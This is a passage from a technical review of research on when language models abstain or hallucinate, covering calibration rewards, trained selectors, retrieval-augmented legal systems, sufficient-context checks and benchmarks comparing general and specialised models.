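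Even when training succeeds, developers have little control over the coverage it produces. When Wei and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5, abstentions on CRAG, with retrieved documents, rose from 15% to 34%. But when Zhang and colleagues, who developed the TAPS method, repeated the experiment without retrieved documents on three models and three other question sets, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations. Lowering the reward for abstaining sometimes even reduced coverage. An outside threshold can make a trained model decline more questions, but it can't recover answers the model never gave.

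Mohamadi and colleagues instead stated the penalty in each mathematics problem and trained a single model to respond to it. As the stated penalty rose from 0 to 10, the model's abstention rate changed by only 8 points, compared with 34 points across models trained separately for each penalty. A service that needs more caution on some questions than on others might therefore need several trained models, or a threshold applied outside the model.

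### Training the confidence instead

Another approach is to train a model to state a useful confidence with each answer and let the service apply the threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with a method called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If *q* is the stated confidence, and *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

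*c* − (*q* − *c*)².

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% confidence gives an average reward of 0.09, while stating 90% gives −0.27. If the answer has a 70% chance, stating 70% gives 0.49. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that this holds in general, provided the measure of forecast error is bounded. Under the unbounded logarithmic score, a model can get a higher reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

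Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the necessary paragraphs removed. Ordinary reinforcement learning left an average gap of 37 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy. RLCR reduced the gap to 3 points, and accuracy stayed about the same (62.1%, compared with 63.0% after ordinary training). On six other datasets, the gap was 40 points before training, 46 after ordinary training, and 21 after RLCR, so ordinary training made calibration worse on subjects it did not cover.

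RLCR's confidence scores were less impressive at ranking answers. On HotpotQA their AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.72 for the token probabilities of answers from the ordinarily trained model, which had no calibration training. On the other datasets, RLCR did better, at 0.68 against 0.60.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, train models directly to rank right answers above wrong ones by confidence. Their method, RLSR, pools 1,536 answers from one training step and sorts them by stated confidence. It rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones by an amount that increases with their confidence rank. For five answers, the amounts would be 0.20, 0.45, 0.78, 1.28 and 2.28, from least to most confident, so the penalty for an error would be more than ten times larger at the top of the ranking than at the bottom. The amounts come from the area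 under the risk-coverage curve, where an error near the top of the ranking raises the selective risk at almost every coverage.

On HotpotQA, again with Qwen2.5-7B, the most confident tenth of answers was 66.0% accurate after RLSR, 53.5% after RLCR and 45.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. RLSR's calibration was worse than RLCR's, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 24 points, compared with 5 for RLCR. RLSR also had the smallest area under the curve on the other datasets.

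The models answered few medical questions when they could abstain, which weakens those results. Luo and colleagues tested the HotpotQA-trained models on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. Each model was 57% to 59% accurate when it answered everything. The researchers then set a threshold on one half of the questions, aiming for 75% accuracy on the other half. RLSR answered 3.0% of the questions and got 78.9% of those right (30 of 38), while RLCR answered 1.4% and got 72.2% right (13 of 18). Chance could easily explain the difference in accuracy.

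*SelectLLM* (Mao, Durand and colleagues, 2026) includes selective prediction in supervised fine-tuning by training a model for its performance on the questions it answers. The paper reports a better balance between coverage and usefulness than standard methods on TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA and MedConceptsQA, a medical dataset.

### A trained model or a separate selector

In the previous section's comparison, models trained to abstain were no better at choosing which questions to decline than a good confidence score applied to the original model. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, October 2026) reports a similar comparison with a larger model, Qwen3-14B, and tests whether the results hold on a different dataset.

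The researchers trained the answering model with four variants of three-outcome reinforcement learning. As an alternative, they left that model unchanged and trained a separate copy, the selector, to judge whether a proposed answer was right. The selector learned from 8,000 graded answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions. A simpler baseline used the original model's P(True) score. The researchers calibrated the selector's score and P(True) on another 500 TriviaQA questions.

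Each method then answered 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and 500 from NQ-Open, which consists of real Google queries. The confidence thresholds were 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which the reinforcement learning had used. At a threshold of *t*, a right answer earned 1 − *t*, a wrong one lost *t* and an abstention earned 0. The researchers repeated the training with three random seeds, which change its random choices. The table averages over seeds and thresholds:

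| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA selective risk | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open selective risk | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Original model's P(True), calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
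| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than P(True) and got fewer of them wrong. Its score was higher with all three seeds and at both thresholds. At the 0.65 threshold, coverage was about the same, but the selective risk was 16.2% for the selector and 23.0% for P(True). At 0.85, P(True) released only two answers out of 2,000, while the selector released 20.9% and got 11.3% of those wrong.

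On NQ-Open, the selector beat P(True) on average but scored below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher. At the 0.85 threshold, it did worse than P(True). It released 4.3% of its answers, and about a third of those were wrong, although the threshold allows for 15%. The selector still ranked the NQ-Open answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.65 for P(True), but its calibration from TriviaQA did not carry over. A sample of marked NQ-Open questions might have corrected the calibration, but Terven and colleagues did not test this.

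Automatic marking also affected the figures, because it counted an answer as wrong unless it matched a listed reference. A partial review of 150 replies found 40 right answers that automatic marking had rejected. Correcting these marks left the selector's advantage on TriviaQA almost unchanged and did not bring its NQ-Open score above zero.

The reinforcement learning results were inconclusive. Changes to the training method helped with some seeds and hurt with others. Each run used only 504 questions, about a quarter of the selector's training set, so the results don't rule out improvement from longer training. One obstacle is that when every reply in a group is an answer, changing the threshold shifts all their rewards equally, and comparing the replies with each other cancels the change. The model therefore learns about the penalty for errors only from groups that mix answers with abstentions.

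Another advantage of the selector for developers is that it leaves the answering model unchanged. But it adds a scoring step to every answer and, like an "I don't know" label, reflects the mistakes of the model it learned from.

### Reasoning training and AbstentionBench

All the experiments so far used questions that have answers, apart from the incomplete problems in HotpotQA. *AbstentionBench* instead covers the six situations listed in the first section, such as false premises, outdated facts and missing details. Kirichenko and colleagues assembled more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, and added answerable ones for comparison. They made some of the unanswerable questions by deleting the context from mathematics and science problems, leaving only the final question. Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and its judgements matched those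 of human markers 88% of the time.

The evaluation covered 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 to 405 billion parameters. The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Larger Llama models did hardly any better than the smallest. Results varied much more between datasets, from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical set. Over-abstention, or declining answerable questions, was rare.

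Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were trained from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B respectively. They were also worse at abstaining on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training usually improves accuracy. When a problem lacked a necessary number, the reasoning models often made one up and used it to solve the problem. Allowing s1.1 to reason for longer, from 512 to 4,096 tokens, made it more accurate on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

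The written reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal signs of whether a problem is solvable, but their answers do not reflect them. This fits the late, weak abstention signal that Nguyen and colleagues found.

Two pairs of models can't show which part of reasoning training is responsible. Both reasoning models had learned from written examples of reasoning, without reinforcement learning of their own. The Tülu 3 models provide better evidence because their developers released a version after each training stage. Abstention improved in most situations during supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences, then fell after the last stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct answers.

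Later results suggest that the reward is a larger problem than the reasoning. In *TruthRL*, models trained with the two-outcome reward soon stopped abstaining almost entirely, while the same training with a three-outcome reward preserved abstention. The models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained on puzzles reasoned at length and still learned to decline hard ones. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, a reasoning model, also declined many of the SimpleQA questions. But these later results all concern questions that have answers, so they don't show that a better reward would restore abstention on unanswerable ones. The models in *AbstentionBench* are also old, so its scores are weak evidence about current models.

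A system prompt that described when to abstain helped somewhat. It made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more, with little increase in mistaken refusals.

### Carrying abstention over to other questions

Zhang, Diao and colleagues called refusal a "meta-skill" because models that had learned it on five datasets also ranked their answers better on a sixth. Wei and colleagues later ran a harder test, giving models trained on CRAG's factual questions the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, which the original model answered with 83.0% accuracy. After fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels, the model declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%. It had learned to decline largely regardless of whether it could solve the problem. The model trained with the three-outcome reward declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

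Abstention learned by reinforcement on CRAG also carried over to three other sets of factual questions, and Mohamadi and colleagues found that it carried over from one set of medical exam questions to another. In both cases, the model had to make the same kind of judgement on the new questions, which was whether it was likely to be right if it answered.

There is less reason to expect abstention to carry over from those questions to unanswerable ones. In the Tülu 3 models, the supervised stage improved abstention in most situations but sharply reduced it when the context lacked a necessary detail. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few such examples. A medical model trained to decline obscure questions about drugs might therefore recommend a dose without asking for the patient's weight, unless its training also included cases with missing details.

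## Experiments on retrieval and answering from sources

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) changes the decision to abstain, because the system has to judge whether the documents it retrieved contain the answer.

### From a document collection to a cited answer

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, built such systems for legal questions. Their settings help to illustrate the usual steps, each of which can introduce errors:

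1. Indexing. A program splits the documents into passages, here of 600 tokens with an overlap of 120, and builds an index. If a document is missing or out of date, no later step can correct that. A passage boundary can also separate a rule from its exception.
2. Search. The program finds the passages that best match the question, here the top ten. It may miss the right passage or return one on the same subject that doesn't answer the question.
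3. Building the prompt. The program puts the passages in front of the model with the question and instructions. Ten passages take up about 6,000 tokens, and irrelevant ones can distract the model.
4. Generation. The model writes an answer. It may misread a passage, combine two passages wrongly or fill a gap from memory.
5. Citation. Many services attach a source to each statement. The source can be real and still not support the statement, a common failure in commercial legal tools.

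The system can abstain after the search if the passages look inadequate. The model can decline during generation if its instructions allow it. A final check can withhold an answer that has low confidence or contains statements the passages don't support.

One common search method, BM25, matches the words of the question and gives more weight to rare words. Another uses an embedding model such as E5, which turns each text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so this method can find a passage that uses different words from the question. On questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, the passages BM25 found contained 82% to 86% of the facts in the reference answers, and those E5 found contained about 66%. Das and colleagues suggest that exact legal terms make word matching more effective.

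### True answers and supported answers

Checking an answer against its source passages tests whether they support it, which is different from whether it is true. Suppose a hospital's collection still holds a guideline with an outdated maximum dose. The check would approve a false answer that repeats the old dose and reject a true one that gives the new dose, which the model recalled from training.

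When GPT-5 answered GDPR questions from BM25 passages, on average 49.6% of the claims in each answer matched the reference answer. Another 48.9% did not match it but were supported by a retrieved passage, and the remaining 1.5% had support from neither. Das and colleagues treat the claims supported only by a passage as errors in which the model misread or overgeneralised a relevant passage. But many of these claims may be true details that the reference answer left out, since GPT-5 made about 18 claims per answer and the passages came from the regulation itself.

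Requiring models to answer only from a source can reduce right answers as well as wrong ones. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested six models with misleading passages, with and without an instruction to rely strictly on the text. On one kind of passage, where following the instruction meant abstaining, the instruction raised abstention from 12% to 78% and cut the wrong answers that the passages suggested from 29% to 15%. It also cut right answers from 57% to 7%, because those answers were true but had no support in the passages. Developers of a legal service might accept this loss so that users can check every statement, but developers of a general assistant might not.

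### Whether the passages contain the answer

A passage can be relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that the "page not found" error was named after. A passage explaining what a 404 error means is highly relevant, but it doesn't name the laboratory.

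Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, therefore replace relevance with a stricter test. Passages are sufficient if someone could construct a plausible answer from them. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the passage adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. A system can use the test on live questions because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. However, the passages don't have to be true, so the hospital's old guideline would pass.

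The researchers labelled 115 pairs of questions and passages by hand, choosing difficult cases in which insufficient passages often mentioned the person or thing in the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with the human labels on 93% of the pairs. The researchers then used the model to label larger datasets.

Of the 115 pairs, 52 had insufficient passages. The models responded to these as follows, with the last column calculated from the others:

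| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 71% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 78% |

All five models declined at least half of these questions, but four of them were usually wrong when they did answer. Even when the passages were sufficient, the models answered between 3% (Claude) and 25% (Gemma) of the questions wrongly, so better search would not remove every error. The models date from 2024, and the sample was small. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, likewise found that answering from inadequate information instead of declining was a major source of error.

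Models also make the opposite error of declining questions that their passages answer. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, a large open model, declined 12% of such questions, and smaller models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tended to decline more.

A model that declined whenever the passages were insufficient would avoid many errors but would also lose many right answers. On the larger datasets, the leading models were right on 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient passages. Sometimes they could answer without the passages, or a passage supplied one missing fact and the model could supply the rest. Other questions had only two possible answers, so a guess could be right.

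Joren and colleagues combined two signals to decide when a model should abstain. A separate model, FLAMe, labels the passages as sufficient or insufficient. The answering model rates its own confidence, using P(True) for open models and a cheaper stated probability for commercial ones. A logistic regression, a simple formula with a weight for each signal, then estimates the chance of a hallucination, and the system abstains if the score fails a threshold. A very confident model can therefore still answer when the passages are insufficient.

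The benefit of adding the sufficiency label to confidence varied by model and dataset. On HotpotQA, it raised accuracy on released answers by more than 10 percentage points for Gemma at the most selective settings, and by more than 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining up to four facts, the label did not help Gemma. The regression gave it a weight of zero, perhaps because Gemma got so few of these questions right that its confidence already identified most of the errors.

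Training the model to decline was less successful. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 2,000 MuSiQue questions. For 400 questions with insufficient passages, they replaced the answer with "I don't know". After training, the model declined 2.2% of test questions, down from 11.8%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The 1,600 examples with answers apparently influenced the model more than the 400 that taught it to decline.

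### How passages affect abstention

Adding passages can make a model abstain less often. In Joren and colleagues' tests, it reduced abstention from 84% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34% to 31% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of this reduction is desirable, because the passages often contained the answer. More worryingly, Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passages and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. However, the second figure covers only questions with insufficient passages, and these may be harder.

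Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, found the opposite effect with questions that neither the passages nor the model could answer. They collected wiki pages about the video game Minecraft as they stood on 31 March 2025, and wrote 300 questions about features that the wiki documented only later. Another 700 questions had answers in the older pages. They tested 27 models, some with step-by-step reasoning both on and off, which made 40 configurations:

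| Retrieval | Unanswerable questions correctly declined | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search, five passages | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches | 46.4% | 69.3% |

One search improved both accuracy and correct abstention. Further searches raised accuracy by less than a point and reduced correct abstention. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called a Sulfur Cube after the first search, but after searching again, it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes. Rewriting the query and re-sorting the results also lowered correct abstention in all 12 models tested.

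Thakur and colleagues do not count a reply as an abstention if it claims that the thing in the question doesn't exist. Asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Qwen3 32B replied that there was no such item and that it would therefore give 0 points. The armour exists and gives 4 points. The model's sources didn't mention the armour, but it had no evidence that the armour didn't exist. Without retrieval, turning on reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention in 8 of 13 models, most often because they denied that the thing existed instead of saying they didn't know.

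Models trained specifically to abstain declined more unanswerable questions, but they also declined many answerable ones. Trust-Align 3B declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it came from, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, studied questions that no document could settle, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, how many eggs tigers lay, or what the capital of "Georgia" is. Giving nine models a search tool raised accuracy on comparable answerable questions from 56% to 69% and lowered abstention on the unanswerable ones from about 54% to 48%. Most of this drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell from 61% to 28%. The rates for the other eight fell by an average of about 2.5 points.

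These results may differ because of what each search returns. The Minecraft passages list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, so the absence of copper is easy to notice. A search about tigers and eggs returns pages about tigers, none of which needs to mention that they don't lay eggs.

Google uses the sufficiency test to trigger further searches. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a product in which a checking model identifies what is missing, such as a patient's allergies, and requests a new search for it. The system correctly answered 90.1% of the questions in FramesQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. Those questions have answers, so the result doesn't show whether the system stops and declines when there is nothing to find. In *DeclineCraft*, additional searches did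 harm in that situation.

### Eight legal systems

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examined the answers of eight legal RAG systems claim by claim. Each system paired a retriever (BM25 or E5) with a general model (Llama-3.1-8B, Mixtral-8x7B, GPT-4 or GPT-5). The systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 wrote the questions and reference answers, and one legal expert checked them.

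An automatic checker split each answer into claims and compared them with the source text. The main measure is the share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. The stricter measure counts only contradicted claims.

| System | GDPR: unsupported or contradicted | GDPR: contradicted only | Civil code: unsupported or contradicted | Civil code: contradicted only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
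| BM25 + Llama | 29.5% | 20.8% | 45.8% | 24.4% |
| E5 + Llama | 48.3% | 24.1% | 32.1% | 27.9% |
| BM25 + Mixtral | 20.1% | 20.8% | 41.1% | 27.9% |
| E5 + Mixtral | 21.5% | 10.7% | 13.7% | 20.2% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 30.9% | 14.7% | 15.5% | 20.8% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 20.1% | 11.4% | 9.5% | 14.8% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 20.1% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 16.6% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 36.2% | 5.3% | 22.0% | 20.8% |

By the main measure, between 8.3% and 48.3% of answers contained a hallucination, though most of those had only one hallucinated claim. Long answers do worse on this measure because they have more chances to include an error. BM25 with GPT-5 and E5 with Mixtral had similar rates on the GDPR, but GPT-5 made three times as many claims per answer, and a much smaller share of them were hallucinated (1.5%, compared with 4.7%).

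Counting only contradicted claims narrows the range to 5.3–27.9% and changes the ranking. E5 with GPT-5 moves from second worst to best on the GDPR, which suggests that most of its hallucinations there were unsupported additions rather than contradictions of the law.

The stricter figures are unreliable, however. In five of the 16 comparisons, more answers are counted as containing a contradicted claim than as containing an unsupported or contradicted one, which is impossible if both measures use the same labels. The measures may compare claims with different texts, so a claim could contradict the reference answer while a retrieved passage supports it. The checker is also poor at recognising contradictions. In the researchers' earlier test on the GDPR, the expert found 7 contradictions among 453 claims. The published rates imply that the checker flagged about 38 claims, one of them correctly.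 On the civil code, it flagged roughly 33, 8 of them correctly.

Neither search method was better overall. GPT-4 hallucinated less with E5 on both laws, and GPT-5 hallucinated less with BM25. Llama did better with BM25 on the GDPR and with E5 on the civil code. On the civil code, BM25 found about 65% of the facts in the reference answers for Llama and Mixtral, and about 91% for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The search should not depend on which model writes the answer, so the models may not have received the same passages, which complicates the comparison.

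#### False-premise questions

One question in the benchmark asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, and a good answer would say so. Many systems accepted the premise and described a procedure.

The benchmark has only 13 false-premise questions, too few for firm conclusions. BM25 with GPT-5 made no unsupported claims on any of them, whereas BM25 with Mixtral made at least one in each of its five civil code answers.

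A separate test of 142 questions, written by another legal expert, gives better evidence. It included 26 questions with false premises about the GDPR and a similar number about the civil code. The researchers tested the six systems that did not use Mixtral. On the GDPR, all six hallucinated more often on false-premise questions (11.5% to 53.9% of answers) than on general research questions (0% to 34.4%). On the civil code, four of the six did. BM25 with GPT-5, which had been perfect on the 13 benchmark questions, hallucinated on about 31% of the GDPR ones and 32% of the civil code ones.

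Das and colleagues conclude that their main findings carry over to the expert's questions. This holds for Llama, which generally did poorly, but less so for the best systems. BM25 with GPT-5 had the lowest rate on the benchmark's civil code questions, at 8.3%, but its rate on the expert's questions was 33.8%. GPT-4 did better than GPT-5 on the expert's questions with either search method.

### Checking a claim piece by piece

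The legal study checked claims after the systems had answered. A system could instead check its claims before answering, and abstain if the evidence is weak. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) tested this on scientific claims.

To check a claim such as "the drug lowers blood pressure in pregnant women", a language model first splits it into conditions, for example that the study involved pregnant women and that their blood pressure fell after they took the drug, and marks the essential ones. A smaller model then compares each condition with every sentence of the evidence and records the highest score for support and the highest for contradiction. Fixed cut-offs turn these scores into a label of supported, contradicted or missing.

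The system rejects the claim if the evidence contradicts any essential condition, and accepts it only if the evidence supports all of them. Otherwise its verdict is "not enough information". Separately, it calculates its confidence as

max |support − contradiction|,

taken over the essential conditions, and abstains if this falls below a threshold. Suppose the first condition scores 0.95 for support and 0.02 for contradiction, and the second scores 0.30 and 0.25. The confidence is 0.93, although the evidence says almost nothing about whether blood pressure fell. Using the maximum lets one well-supported condition hide a doubtful one, which may make the score a poor guide to when to abstain.

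The researchers tested six language models on SciFact, a set of scientific claims with evidence, and PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about medical abstracts. On SciFact, all six had error rates of about 60% when they answered everything and about 50% when they abstained on the fifth of claims they were least confident about. On PubMedQA, abstaining on the least confident fifth slightly raised the error rate on the remaining answers for every model. GPT-4o-mini's error rate, for example, rose from 51.5% to 56.0%.

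Abdaljalil and colleagues prove that risk falls as coverage falls, but their proof assumes that more confident answers are more likely to be right. The PubMedQA results violate this assumption. Unlike the methods described earlier, this one has no calibration step to certify a limit on risk. It traces the risk-coverage curve, and the user must choose the threshold.

Splitting the claims did not help either. When the researchers checked each claim whole, the error rate at 80% coverage was nearly the same on SciFact and much lower on PubMedQA (47%, compared with about 66% for GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large with splitting). They attribute the lower error rate to earlier abstention, but abstention can't explain why accuracy at full coverage also rose, from 35% to 55% for GPT-5.2. Splitting is still useful for identifying which part of a claim lacks evidence.

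A more basic problem with the SciFact results is that every claim in the test must have been labelled "not enough information". With the evidence check switched off, the system gave every claim that verdict by default and scored 100%. The full system's 40% accuracy therefore means that it accepted or rejected about 60% of the claims when the evidence could not settle them. The test does not measure how well the system recognises claims that the evidence does settle.

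### What a trusted collection adds

Restricting the search to a trusted collection slightly increased abstention in the one direct comparison among these studies. Xie and colleagues gave six models the same questions with different sources. The models declined 50.2% of the unanswerable questions when they used a current copy of Wikipedia and 46.5% when they searched the open web. Their accuracy on answerable questions was 71.4% with Wikipedia and 72.3% with the web. A noisy collection of web pages that excluded Wikipedia led to almost as much abstention as Wikipedia did, so the trustworthiness of the text does not fully explain the difference.

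A trusted collection matters more for whether an answer supported by its sources is true. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave small models five passages per question. In one condition, the researchers altered one passage and the other four lacked the answer, so the models should have abstained. Instructing the models to abstain when the evidence was inadequate did not protect them from the plausible but false passage. Carefully selecting and updating documents can prevent this kind of error and lets users check a citation against a source they have reason to trust.

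Even a perfect collection of documents rarely includes statements that something doesn't exist. Xie and colleagues sorted the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. Models abstained on 16% to 20% of questions when they retrieved only the first kind, and on 89% to 99% when they retrieved only the second. But only 13% to 22% of the retrieved documents indicated that there was no answer. Adding artificial documents that did so to the collection raised abstention by just 3.6 points, partly because the search often ranked them too low. Changing the instructions, such as by adding examples of good abstention, raised abstention by 10 to 13 points and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points.

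Developers of a legal tool could add notes on common misconceptions, such as the supposed GDPR registry, but they can't anticipate every false premise. A tool that relies on a closed collection of documents may also treat a new law as nonexistent because the documents predate it, as Qwen3 did with copper horse armour.

The choice of model can affect hallucination even when the documents are the same. On the GDPR, E5 found about the same share of the relevant facts for all four models in the legal study, but the share of answers with a hallucination ranged from 20.1% with GPT-4 to 48.3% with Llama. All four were general models, so the study does not test whether further training on law would have reduced those errors.

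## Experiments comparing a general model with its specialised version

The most direct way to test whether specialised training reduces hallucination is to train a copy of a general model further on one field, then ask both models the same questions. Developers do this further training in two main ways. In continued pretraining, the copy keeps learning to predict the next word, now in text from that field. In domain fine-tuning, it learns from examples of the task, such as medical questions with good answers.

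*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) lists the training data of several medical models. BioMistral-7B is the general model Mistral-7B-Instruct with continued pretraining on open-access papers from the PubMed archive. Meditron is Llama 2 trained further on PubMed articles and clinical guidelines. Med42's training data included exam questions and medical flashcards.

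The two models in such a pair have the same architecture and size, and both build on the same pretraining on web text. Any difference in their results must therefore come from later training, chance or the choice of prompts. Even a difference caused by later training may not come from its medical or legal content, because the two models often differ in post-training too. Separating these effects would require a third copy, trained on general text for as long as the specialised model and by the same method. None of the studies of released pairs below includes one.

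The general model may also have been trained on a lot of medical text. Jeong and colleagues point out that developers of general models rarely disclose their training text, which could include the same papers used to train the medical version. Comparing the two models therefore measures the effect of extra medical training, not of all medical training. Most studies of such pairs measure only accuracy, not how often either model declines to answer.

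### Questions about things that do not exist

*PhantomBench* (June 2026) measures abstention by asking about invented terms and entities. A program joins pieces of real technical words, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule". It then uses the new word to replace half the words of a real term, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". It makes entities by combining a common pattern with a more specific phrase, as in a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". The full set has 36,901 terms from medicine, science and law, and 25,510 entities such as festivals, elections and disasters.

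The researchers searched for each invented name, in four styles of capitalisation, in Dolma, a collection of about 2.3 trillion tokens from web pages, papers, books and code. They discarded any name that appeared even once. A remaining name could still refer to something real if that thing is missing from the collection or dates from after 2023. A phrase can also make sense even if it never appears there. For example, the benchmark includes "levamisole dermatitis", which reads naturally as skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole.

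For each name, the researchers asked the models whether it exists, what it means, and when and where it originated or took place. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each reply as an abstention or an answer. Replies that expressed uncertainty, asked for context or suggested another term the user might have meant counted as abstentions. On a sample of 120 replies, Gemini's labels matched those of human annotators at least as often as the annotators' labels matched one another. The hallucination rate is the share of all questions that a model answered without abstaining.

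Six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about the full set. The table gives their average rate, along with the models that had the lowest and highest rates overall:

| Question | Average of six models | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 16.2% | 10.0% | 46.5% |
| What does it mean? | 33.4% | 13.8% | 86.7% |
| When? | 22.0% | 1.4% | 76.7% |
| Where? | 28.7% | 4.0% | 83.5% |

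Models often denied that a thing existed when asked directly, but described it when the question implied that it existed. In a smaller test on terms, questions about a term's etymology, uses or related concepts also produced more hallucinations than questions about dates and places. The researchers suggest this is because a date or place has to be specific, whereas many different explanations of what something is for would sound plausible.

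Larger models were not always better at abstaining. Averaged over smaller sets of terms and entities, the hallucination rate of the Qwen 3 models fell from 21% at 1.7 billion parameters to 7% at 14 billion, then rose to 18% at 32 billion. The rate for Llama rose from 8% at 8 billion parameters to 22% at 70 billion.

The reasoning models also did poorly when a question assumed that a term existed. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated on 4% of questions about whether a term existed, but on 55% of questions about what it meant. At the medium setting, the rate on questions about meaning fell to 41%, which the researchers take as evidence that more reasoning does not increase hallucination. However, their rates leave out replies that ran past the length limit, which were common at the medium setting. On questions about where a term originated, the model completed only 25% of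 its replies at that setting, so the two settings are hard to compare.

All of these models answered without searching the web. The researchers noticed that commercial chatbots often abstain on invented names after a search finds nothing. The strongest models of 2026 might do better even without search, since the best model tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made up meanings for 35% of the invented terms.

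### Three pairs with mixed results

*PhantomBench* also compares three specialised models with general ones, using 1,102 invented medical terms and 725 invented legal terms. MedGemma is Google's medical version of Gemma 3, and SaulLM is a legal version of Mistral. The rates are averages over the four types of question:

| Field | General model | Hallucination rate | Specialised model | Hallucination rate |
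|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B | 90.1% | MedGemma 4B | 47.2% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B | 66.8% | BioMistral 7B | 76.0% |
| Law | Mistral 7B | 63.8% | SaulLM 7B | 89.7% |

The rate nearly halved in one pair and rose in the other two, by 9 and 26 percentage points. Each comparison used hundreds of terms, so these changes are unlikely to be due to chance.

Post-training may explain part of the difference. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google used the same post-training recipes for MedGemma as for Gemma 3 and added medical data. One stage was distillation, in which a model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to each possible next token. MedGemma therefore learned from medical text with a teacher that already followed instructions. BioMistral's developers took a chat model and trained it further to predict the text of research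 papers. A paper about carotid stenosis explains the condition, but it gives a model little practice at saying that it doesn't recognise a term. As the theory of guessing predicts, this training could weaken what the chat model had learned about declining to answer.

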